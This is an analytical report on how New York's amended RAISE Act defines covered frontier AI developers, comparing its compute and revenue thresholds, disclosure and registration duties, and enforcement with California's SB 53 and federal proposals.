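New York's law omits some of the language about smaller developers in California's SB 53. SB 53's findings state an intent to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but add that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require more legislation. SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold. The omissions do not change who is covered, though a court interpreting an unclear definition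 would have less evidence of what the legislature intended.

The two states' definitions could also diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It must consider whether developers can determine their status before training begins and whether outsiders can verify it. New York's regulator will publish annual reports starting in 2028 and may use them to recommend changes to the RAISE Act. Neither agency can change the thresholds itself, so if California's legislature changed a threshold, New York's would have to pass another amendment to keep the laws aligned.

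### The disclosure statement and the regulator's costs

New York's section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) has no counterpart in SB 53. It bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless the developer has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which had opened registration by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

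The statement lists the developer's business names, main address, New York offices and three contacts. A privately held developer must also name everyone who has a stake of 5% or more or had one in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so many public companies will have no owner to name. Developers must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially or the ownership of the frontier model does. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed.

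A company with enough revenue becomes a large frontier developer when it starts training its first frontier model, and from then on it may not develop one in New York without a current statement. To comply, a newcomer has to file its statement before the law technically requires it to.

The Act divides the office's costs "in pro rata shares" but does not specify the basis for dividing them. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers registered, an equal split would charge each $1 million. A split by revenue would charge a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold far less than one of the largest technology companies. The office could use its rulemaking power to settle the basis.

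### The undefined "large frontier model"

The provision that enforces the disclosure requirement lets the office fine "any person" that has no current disclosure on file and builds, releases or runs a "large frontier model" partly in New York. The Act doesn't define "large frontier model" or use the term anywhere else, though it does define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer." Morrison Foerster's summary repeats the phrase without comment.

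The phrase more likely means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer than an especially large frontier model, because the Act gives no second threshold for deciding which models are especially large. The fine applies when a disclosure is not made "as required by this section", and the section requires disclosures only from large frontier developers. For the same reason, "any person" should not include a bank that runs another company's model on its own servers.

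The ban covers activity in New York "in whole or in part", but the fine covers activity there only "in part", which looks like another slip. Read literally, the fine would not apply to a developer whose model operated entirely within the state. Few models would fit that description, and a court would probably read the two provisions together.

The fine is $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A full year of fines would come to $365,000, or 0.07% of $500 million. The attorney general could probably also seek the larger penalties in section 1427, since the Act requires developers to send the disclosure statement.

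### Eight days in March 2026

The passed text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026. The Assembly passed the amendment on 11 March, early enough to prevent any gap, but the legislature did not deliver it to Hochul until 20 March, and she signed it a week later.

On the wording of the statutes, the $100 million tests were therefore in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March. Counsel Stack's *Scope* (2026), a copy of section 1424 from the old article, carries a note giving 19 March 2026 as its effective date. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* records the Act as starting that day. Both may simply have applied the ninety-day rule, and neither is evidence that anyone enforced the old text. (The replacement article reused the section numbers. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) has a different provision under the same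 number, marked as effective on 1 January 2027.)

State officials seem to have disregarded the March date, as the lawyer Michael Atleson had said they would. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026), a list for that month, includes three other laws starting on 19 March but not the RAISE Act. The list gives no reason, but its compilers probably expected the amendment to postpone the Act. Outside lawyers had given conflicting dates for months. Alston & Bird (2026) set out the $100 million tests and gave 19 March as the effective date, while A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2025) gave January 2027.

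The legislature also wrote the amendment on the assumption that the old text had not yet taken effect. One section, effective immediately, changed the old text's start date to 1 January 2027. Another started the replacement article on the same date as the old one. If the old text had already taken effect on 19 March, someone could argue that the new definitions did too. The state's published code follows the simpler reading, and the New York State Senate marks the new definitions as effective on 1 January 2027, but the amendment does not expressly cancel the eight days.

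The duties and higher fines in the signed text applied during that period. New York's General Construction Law generally preserves penalties incurred before a repeal, so the attorney general might still be able to sue over a violation committed then, though no such case is publicly known.

The developers most likely to meet the $100 million tests had been subject to California's SB 53 since 1 January 2026, and Atleson considered that law "not that different" from the signed text. Borgia expected most companies to put little effort into complying with a text that was about to change. The only visible result of the eight days is that some legal databases list March 2026 as the Act's effective date.

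## Who came in and who went out when the tests changed

The table below applies the passed text and the 2026 text to eight invented developers. Each has only the models listed, and every model is general-purpose except the protein model. "All duties" means everything the passed text requires of a large developer or the 2026 text requires of a large frontier developer, so the duties differ between the two columns. "Lighter duties" are those of a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less.

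| Developer | Passed text | 2026 text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $80 million | No duties | Lighter or all duties, depending on revenue | Came in |
| Used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, costing $115 million in all | Probably all duties | Lighter or all duties, depending on revenue | Probably in before, clearly in now |
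| Has begun its first run, planned at 2 × 10^26 operations | No duties yet | Lighter or all duties, depending on revenue | Came in earlier |
| Trained a $150 million frontier model and distilled it into a $20 million model with 10^25 operations | All duties, for both models | Duties for the larger model only | Distilled model went out |
| Trained a protein model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $180 million | All duties | Probably none | Probably went out |
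| Bought all rights in a finished $150 million frontier model | All duties | None | Went out |
| AI unit with $10 million in revenue and a $150 million frontier model, whose parent has $8 billion in revenue | All duties | All duties | Stayed in |
| Lab with $50 million in revenue that has spent $400 million on frontier models | All duties | Lighter duties | Stayed in, with fewer duties |

Coverage moved in both directions, but some of these developers may not exist yet.

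### The price of 10^26 operations

The $80 million model escaped the passed text only because it was cheap. Whether anyone could train such a model depends mainly on what chips cost to rent. For an Nvidia H100 at 40% utilization, slightly above the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, their formula gives:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

Dividing $100 million by 70 million hours gives a break-even price of about $1.42 an hour. The cost condition excludes a model that has just passed the compute threshold only if the hourly price is lower than that, at least if all the operations fall in the final run.

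Less precise arithmetic and newer chips both raise the break-even price, because a developer gets more operations from each hour it pays for. The table takes the H100's peak speed for less precise arithmetic from Denain and Wu. The peak speed for Nvidia's newer B200, 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, comes from *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continuing the training of existing models. All three rows assume 40% utilization.

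| Chip and arithmetic | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Break-even price per hour | Late-2026 price per hour | Cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, ordinary precision | 70 million | $1.42 | $3.53 | $248 million |
| H100, lower precision | 46 million | $2.18 | $3.53 | $162 million |
| B200, ordinary precision | 31 million | $3.24 | $9.52 | $294 million |

The H100 price is the median of 36 advertised rates in mid-October, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Completed rentals were cheaper, at $2.74 an hour, but the passed text uses published prices, and even $2.74 is above both H100 break-even prices. The B200 price is for late November and comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At these prices the cost condition would exclude no model in any of the three rows, so removing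 it would not bring in any developer who started training then.

That result is fairly secure for the H100 and less so for the B200. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip industry analysts SemiAnalysis, lists the B200 at $3.68 in April 2026, which would make the model cost about $114 million. If lower-precision arithmetic speeds up a B200 by the same proportion as an H100, the break-even price rises to about $4.96. The model would then cost $74 million at the April price and $192 million at the November one. *Thomson* reports 85% utilization for one stage of training on long sequences, far above what Denain and Wu assume. At that rate, the B200's break-even price would be $6.88 even at ordinary precision.

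The choice of which published prices to average could also matter. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reports that H100s were offered in July at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour. At ordinary precision, 10^26 operations would cost $97 million at the lowest rate and $863 million at the highest, and a fair average would not be near the low end.

The passed text's limit to the final training run also affected which developers it covered. If that run accounted for only 60% of a model's operations, a developer using H100s and less precise arithmetic would count $97 million rather than $162 million. The 2026 text covers this model, but the passed text did not, even at late-2026 prices, if its compute condition is read as covering all training and its cost condition as covering only the final run.

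Critics of the same cost condition in SB 1047 had expected cheaper computing to weaken it, and for a while computing did get cheaper. SemiAnalysis's range for H100 contracts fell from $2.50–3.10 an hour in early 2024 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. The low end of the October range is just above the ordinary break-even price, and the whole range is below the break-even price for less precise arithmetic. But those were contract prices, and SemiAnalysis's broader index was still $2.84.

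A shortage then pushed prices back up. By April 2026 contract prices ranged from $2.10 to $2.70, and SemiAnalysis, which described the market in *The Great GPU Shortage*, listed on-demand H100s as sold out. The market may have turned again more recently, as The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Dropping the cost condition therefore seems to have hardly widened the definition in the year the legislature did it, but to be a change that will matter if computing becomes much cheaper.

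### Reinforcement learning and unfinished runs

Reinforcement learning and other later stages of training now clearly count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a model can cross it with less pre-training. If the later stages add a share r of the pre-training operations, the model crosses the threshold once pre-training exceeds 10^26 ÷ (1 + r). That is 9.1 × 10^25 operations if r is 10%, and 5 × 10^25 if the later stages use as many operations as pre-training. *DeepSeek V4*, an unofficial summary of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model designs, puts post-training for V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. The share of operations was probably lower, since reinforcement learning tends to cost more per operation.

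This may have mattered for some real models. Epoch AI guessed that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, and labeled the estimate speculative. If the true figure is in the lower half of that range, whether the model counts could depend on the later stages of training.

For a company with low revenue, becoming a frontier developer partway through its first large training run changes little in practice. It has no transparency report to publish until it releases the model, so its main new duty at the start is to avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company with high revenue needs a published framework as soon as it becomes a frontier developer.

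It is less clear whether the incident rules apply to a partly trained model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) describes a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model that has used 4 × 10^25 so far doesn't fit that description, so on a literal reading the theft of its weights is not a critical safety incident, even if someone dies as a result. But the same section refers to a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which treats a model as a frontier model while it is still being trained. A court would probably prefer that reading, because otherwise the developer would have a duty to report incidents but no incident would qualify.

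### Distilled and scientific models

The lab with a $150 million flagship model and a $20 million distilled version is covered under both texts, but the 2026 text removes every duty attached to the smaller model. The lab can release that model without even the short transparency report.

This probably affects more products than any other change, because leading labs sell small models alongside their large ones. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, less than a tenth of the threshold. The passed text would not necessarily have covered them either, since their teachers might not have met the main test. But as labs' flagship models pass 10^26 operations, more of their small models would have had qualifying teachers.

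How a small model is made could still bring it back under the definition. If a student model is trained from scratch on its teacher's answers, only the operations from its own training count. Some developers instead prune the teacher, cutting out parts and retraining what is left. Heavy pruning might be one of the "material modifications" that the 2026 text adds to the original training run. If so, the pruned model's total would include the teacher's 10^26 operations. The text doesn't specify how much of the teacher must remain.

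The protein model is no longer covered because it is probably not a foundation model. Its developer could argue that a system producing only protein sequences is not "designed for generality of output", even if users could adapt it to many tasks, such as designing enzymes or antibodies.

This exclusion seems odd, because expert-level help with a biological weapon is one of the 2026 text's catastrophic risks, and a biology model might offer more of that help than a chatbot does. However, it seems to have excluded no known model. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 operations, in a survey with entries up to about mid-2025, and found none. The specialized models closest to the threshold were video generators. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo models had probably passed 10^25. It is less clear whether a video generator has general output, since it can depict almost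 anything but only as video.

### Buying a finished model

The buyer of a finished model no longer takes over the seller's duties. However, selling an unreleased model for someone else's use counts as deploying it, so a seller that is a frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report first. The buyer could then release the model to the public without publishing its own report. The seller would remain a frontier developer but might never hear of an incident at the buyer's company.

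The gap would be widest after a bankruptcy. If a failed lab sold its model at auction and then dissolved, no frontier developer would have duties for the model, though the buyer might have millions of users. The passed text would have made the buyer responsible. Sales in which the seller keeps no rights seem to be rare. Companies more often license a model, which creates no duties under either text.

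### AI units inside large companies

The AI unit with $10 million in revenue has the same status under both texts, because of its own spending under the earlier text and its parent's revenue under the later one. Without the rule on affiliates, a large corporation could have moved its AI work into a subsidiary with little revenue and faced only the lighter duties.

A parent company's high revenue does not make its AI unit a covered developer unless the unit has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has far more than $500 million in revenue, but Epoch AI estimates that its Metabrain model took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a ninth of the threshold. Aramco therefore has no duties for that model under either version of the act.

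### Labs with large budgets and little revenue

The lab that spends $400 million and earns $50 million is the case that worried the bill's supporters most. During the negotiations of December 2025, Route Fifty reported that a revenue test would leave out companies that made less profit, "like those in China", even if they trained with a great deal of computing power. (The test uses gross revenue, so a company that loses billions can still be a large frontier developer.)

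The problem extends beyond China. Money from investors isn't revenue, so an American lab could raise $5 billion, spend $400 million of it on training and stay in the lower tier. Low revenue doesn't make its model any safer. A lab that can pay for that much computing can presumably also pay for a safety plan, so the usual reason for a size threshold, that small companies can't afford to comply, doesn't apply.

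The gap widens further because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A lab that releases its first product in January 2027 and earns $3 billion from it that year doesn't need a framework until 1 January 2028, when its model might be a year old and widely used. Under the passed text, the lab would have needed a protocol before the release.

Such a lab is still a frontier developer if its model passes 10^26 operations, so it must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. This only partly answers the concern, especially for a lab that doesn't sell its model. Safe Superintelligence, which may have trained large models without selling anything, would not have to publish a report while it kept them to itself, and section 1427 would set no penalty for breaching its other duties. Under the passed text, the company would have needed a full safety protocol before using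 the model internally.

The other reply is that many low-revenue labs have never exceeded 10^26 operations, so the main test in the passed text did not cover them either. That can only be checked company by company.

### Four developers under both texts

A developer's tier on 1 January 2027 depends on its 2026 revenue, which no company will know until the year ends. For most of the developers below, the exact figure won't change the tier.

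| Developer and model | Estimated training compute | Over $500 million in 2026 revenue? | Passed text, main test | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes, with affiliates | Passes | All duties |
| Aramco, Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Fails | None |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | About 10^25 | Makes no difference | Fails | None |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Uncertain | Would decide its tier | Uncertain | Uncertain |

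SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Even at $79 million per 10^26 operations, the lowest cost that follows from Denain and Wu's assumptions, Grok 4 would have cost almost $400 million. Under the affiliate rule, the company's sales of AI products don't have to reach $500 million, because SpaceX's revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet also counts.

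The DeepSeek figure is a calculation from the model's published size. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time, according to The Decoder, and the summary *DeepSeek V4* gives about 33 trillion training tokens. At the usual six operations per token for each active parameter, that gives:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

Even if post-training took as many operations as pre-training, V4-Pro would reach only a fifth of the threshold. At the H100 prices used above, its pre-training would cost between $16 million and $24 million. That would have met the passed text's $5 million minimum if New York could show that DeepSeek had distilled the model from a qualifying teacher, but the company would have had to spend about $76 million more on frontier models to become a large developer. Judging by this model alone, DeepSeek would not have been covered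 under the passed text either, so the revenue test did not change its status.

Other Chinese startups are probably in a similar position. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. China's largest technology companies, by contrast, have plenty of revenue. Epoch AI put ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25 operations and Huawei's Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25, so the compute threshold has kept those models out of the Act. If ByteDance or Huawei trained a model past that threshold and offered it in New York, the company would owe every duty in the 2026 text.

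Moonshot is the difficult case. Soon after Kimi K3's release, scaling01 reported in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking is little evidence of how many operations were used to train it. Epoch AI can estimate compute from test scores for older language models, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but does not use the method for reasoning models. By the six-operations rule, a developer training on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, would need about 500 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations in pre-training, ten times as many as V4-Pro uses. Moonshot might also have used more tokens or a great deal of reinforcement learning.

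If Kimi K3 passed the threshold, the objection to the revenue test applies fully to Moonshot. At the prices in the first two rows of the chip table, a model above 10^26 operations costs well over $100 million, so the passed text would have given Moonshot every duty, while the 2026 text does so only if the company's revenue is high enough. If Kimi K3 fell short, Moonshot has no duties under the 2026 text and would have had none under the passed text unless it had also spent heavily on qualifying distillations.

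The second reply therefore works for DeepSeek, but it also points to a weakness in the computing threshold. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a much smaller gap than in computing. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, describes the Chinese models as competitive on capability and far cheaper. People worried about what such models can do have more reason to object to the 10^26 threshold, which every version of the Act has used, than to the switch from spending to revenue.

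The reply may also stop holding fairly soon. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A lab that started at V4-Pro's level and kept that pace would pass 10^26 operations in about seventeen months. After that, whether it had to publish a safety framework would depend on its revenue.

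## Applying the thresholds before January 2027

Under the 2026 text, each developer works out for itself whether the Act covers it. There is no procedure for asking the state to rule on a model or a company in advance, so the state will usually first hear from a large frontier developer when that company registers.

### Registration and enforcement

The Act's regulator in the Department of Financial Services is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). In September 2026, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as its deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Gilman was DIGIT's first full-time employee, though other staff in the department were already preparing for the law.

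DIGIT opened its online registration portal on 10 November, 52 days before the deadline of 1 January 2027. Only large frontier developers have to use it. WRFA, a local radio station, had overstated the requirement when it told listeners that AI developers would have to register "come November".

There is no public sign yet that anyone has registered. Two days after the registration portal opened, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported that the portal was behind a login and that neither the Act nor the governor's announcement named a company the law covers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must register, which is a reasonable inference from their size, but the state had not said so.

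DIGIT's published list of registrants won't include every developer the Act covers, because smaller frontier developers don't file. A company may be missing because its models fall below the compute threshold, its revenue is too low, or it has broken the law, and a reader can't determine which from the list alone.

DIGIT can itself impose the $1,000 daily penalty for failing to file, after giving notice and holding a hearing. The attorney general has to sue for the larger penalties. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit to lead that work. Its head is Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will also enforce state laws on chatbots and intimate images.

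### Counting operations and revenue

DIGIT does not appear to have published any rule or guidance on how to count training operations or affiliates' revenue, so developers have only the statute's text, which leaves some choices open.

Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 32 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per token for each active parameter. But developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during training and recalculating them later. If the developer recalculates all of them, the chips perform about eight operations instead of six, and the total is 1.28 × 10^26. The Act's threshold applies to the computing power used to train the model, which seems to include the repeated work. A developer that relied on the standard formula could therefore wrongly conclude that its model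 was below the threshold.

The revenue test is also unclear about sales between companies in the same group. Suppose a lab earns $300 million from its customers. A sister company earns $150 million from its own customers and another $100 million by selling computing to the lab. The two companies' revenues add up to $550 million, but the group's consolidated accounts, which leave out internal sales, would show $450 million. The Act refers to what the companies "collectively had" in "annual gross revenues". "Collectively" suggests the consolidated figure, since internal sales bring no money into the group, but "gross" can support the other reading.

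It is also unclear how to count revenue when a lab is sold. If a large retailer buys a lab on 20 December 2026, the retailer is the lab's affiliate on 1 January 2027, but it was not an affiliate for most of 2026, the year whose revenue counts. The more sensible reading includes the retailer's revenue for all of 2026. Otherwise a large company could buy a lab each January and keep it in the lower tier for nearly twelve months.

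Companies with revenue close to $500 million also face a practical difficulty, because the registration deadline falls the day after the revenue year ends. A developer that closes its books on 15 February and finds it had $510 million in revenue would already be 45 days late, with daily penalties totaling $45,000. It would also have gone that long without the published framework the Act requires, which could bring a larger penalty. Registering early avoids this, but the company may then have to pay a share of DIGIT's costs, and nobody outside the state knows yet how large that share will be.

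The Act does not expressly require anyone to report training compute or revenue. But the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", in the text printed by the New York State Senate, so DIGIT could add both figures to the form. The figures would help DIGIT check the companies that register. For companies that wrongly decide the Act does not cover them and never fill in the form, the state may have to start from published accounts, press reports and outside estimates of training compute.

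### What DIGIT can change by rule

Section 1429 (New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026) lets DIGIT adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" but does not mention the definitions. An agency with a general power like this can explain a statute's terms, but it can't replace a number the legislature chose. DIGIT therefore could not raise the threshold to 10^27 operations, lower the revenue figure or bring back the rule on distilled models.

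Whether it could write rules on counting is less clear. The New York State Senate's *Rules and regulations*, a section of the Financial Services Law about comparing financing offers, explicitly authorizes the head of the same department to make rules on the "calculation or determination of any metric" that a provider must disclose. The RAISE Act has no such phrase, and a developer could argue that the legislature left it out on purpose. That argument seems weak to the extent that applying the thresholds requires first deciding what to count. A rule on what to count would implement the definitions without changing them.

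Such rules could still move companies between tiers without changing the $500 million threshold. The Act does not define "control", which determines who is an affiliate. For example, a technology company with $100 billion in revenue might own 15% of a lab that has a frontier model and $50 million in revenue. The lab would become a large frontier developer if DIGIT presumed control at 10% ownership, but would stay in the lower tier if DIGIT required a majority stake.

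DIGIT may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, and the text does not limit these to large frontier developers. For example, DIGIT might require every frontier developer to report its training compute, which would narrow the gap between the tiers. It probably could not impose requirements on a company that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, because the Act applies only to frontier models. A reporting rule also would not extend the attorney general's penalties to smaller developers.

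### Who can move the lines

Starting in 2028, DIGIT will produce a yearly report with anonymized information about the incidents it has reviewed and other information relevant to model safety. The report will also include any changes to the Act that DIGIT recommends. The Act only requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the senior members of two legislative committees, though WRFA described it as a public report. The legislature does not have to respond, and it can change the definitions without waiting for a recommendation.

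California's review starts a year earlier and must address the definitions each time. The European Union goes further by letting its executive, the Commission, amend the thresholds itself.

| | New York | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25, which creates a presumption that developers can rebut |
| Regular review | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2027 | The Commission amends thresholds when needed |
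| Must the review consider the definitions? | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Who can change the threshold | Legislature | Legislature | Commission |

New York's first review will probably draw on little experience, because by January 2028 the Act will have been in force for one year and the incidents it covers should be rare. DIGIT will also have less information about companies the thresholds missed than about those that registered.

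Since the amendment, at least one proposal in Albany has addressed developers' duties rather than the thresholds. A bill that the New York State Assembly (2026) printed on 29 July would require every large frontier developer to hire an outside verifier each year to assess whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. From 2029 the verifier would need DIGIT's accreditation. This would restore something close to the independent audit that the drafters deleted in June 2025. The bill would not change any coverage definitions, but it would make crossing the $500 million line more expensive.

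Hochul has also said she will look for ways to build on the Act. When she announced Gilman's appointment, she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Such a requirement would also add a duty without changing the thresholds.

### Too many models or too few

The best-developed recent criticism of the 10^26 threshold is Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. It argues that the threshold has "no strong technical basis" and will be both too broad and too narrow.

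One complaint is that the threshold will cover too many models, when some lawmakers wanted special rules for only a handful of exceptional ones. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the number almost doubling every year.

Those projections count models, but the Act's heaviest duties apply to companies. If twenty companies had each trained ten such models, New York would have at most twenty safety frameworks to read. Companies with low revenue wouldn't need a framework and would have only the lighter duties, such as writing a short transparency report for each release and reporting any critical safety incident. Maldonado lists audits among the burdens of covering too many models, but the 2026 text doesn't require them.

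The other, older complaint is that a fixed threshold will miss efficient and distilled models. Reasoning models add to the problem because they do much of their computing when they answer a question, and the Act counts only the computing used in training.

These complaints call for opposite changes to the number. A higher threshold would keep the list short, and a lower one would catch efficient models. Suppose developers need a third as many operations each year to reach a given capability. After three years, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations today would take only:

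10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

If the legislature had meanwhile raised the threshold to 10^27 operations to keep the list short, the Act would not cover a model just below that threshold. Such a model would match one that takes 2.7 × 10^28 operations today, which is 270 times the current threshold.

Maldonado therefore wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would fit the Act's purpose better than counting operations does. But a developer can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and New York's duties begin when training starts. A capability test would have to apply later or rely on forecasts.

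Her aim of keeping the category small raises a separate problem. Under a definition that follows the most advanced models, a model could drop out just because rivals had overtaken it, even though it was no less able to help someone build a weapon. Society might have better defenses by then, but the definition would not measure those.

### The case for a shared line

Hochul defended matching other states as a way to create a "shared benchmark" for AI safety, according to *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). Morrison Foerster suggested in its summary of the amendment that closer alignment with California could make compliance easier for developers operating in several states.

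The benefit of shared tests is larger now that other lawmakers have copied them. Maldonado reports that Illinois's SB 315 matches California's definitions, and Chip Dispatch reports that SB 315 starts in 2027. A developer could then count its computing operations and revenue once and apply the answer in all three states. If only New York raised its threshold, companies would gain little, because they would still have duties in California and Illinois. If only New York lowered its threshold, it would regulate companies that the other two states did not.

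Because all three states use the same compute threshold, a distilled model whose own training took 10^25 operations falls outside the definition in each of them, however capable it is. The states could still apply the same wording differently. If DIGIT presumed control at a 10% stake and California's authorities required a majority, the same lab could count as a large developer in New York but not in California.

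### Federal displacement

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal draft in the House of Representatives, uses the same tests, and Maldonado reports that its definition also matches California's. In June 2026 a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it because it would override state AI laws. The proposal has no effect on New York's Act at present. StateScoop reported that as of mid-November it was still a discussion draft, which its sponsors planned to introduce later and split among several committees.

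If Congress did pass such a law, the matching definitions would not protect New York's version and might make it easier to displace. A federal law that preempted state duties only for the developers it covered would normally leave states free to regulate everyone else, but the RAISE Act covers no one else. The same thresholds would apply under federal law, but developers might no longer have to meet New York's registration requirement or its 72-hour reporting deadline. A federal law without a preemption clause would be less likely to displace New York's rules, since companies can usually comply with both.

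President Trump's December 2025 executive order only directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. StateScoop overstates the order by describing it as a ban on states enforcing those laws, which generally remain enforceable until Congress preempts them or a court blocks them. New York has continued opening its portal and hiring staff. James had also joined a bipartisan coalition against federal legislation that would restrict the states.

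In the New York State Senate's text of the Act, DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to New York's. A frontier developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it must send DIGIT copies of any incident reports that standard requires. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it also violates the Act. This arrangement covers only incident reporting, so a large frontier developer that uses it must still register and publish a framework.
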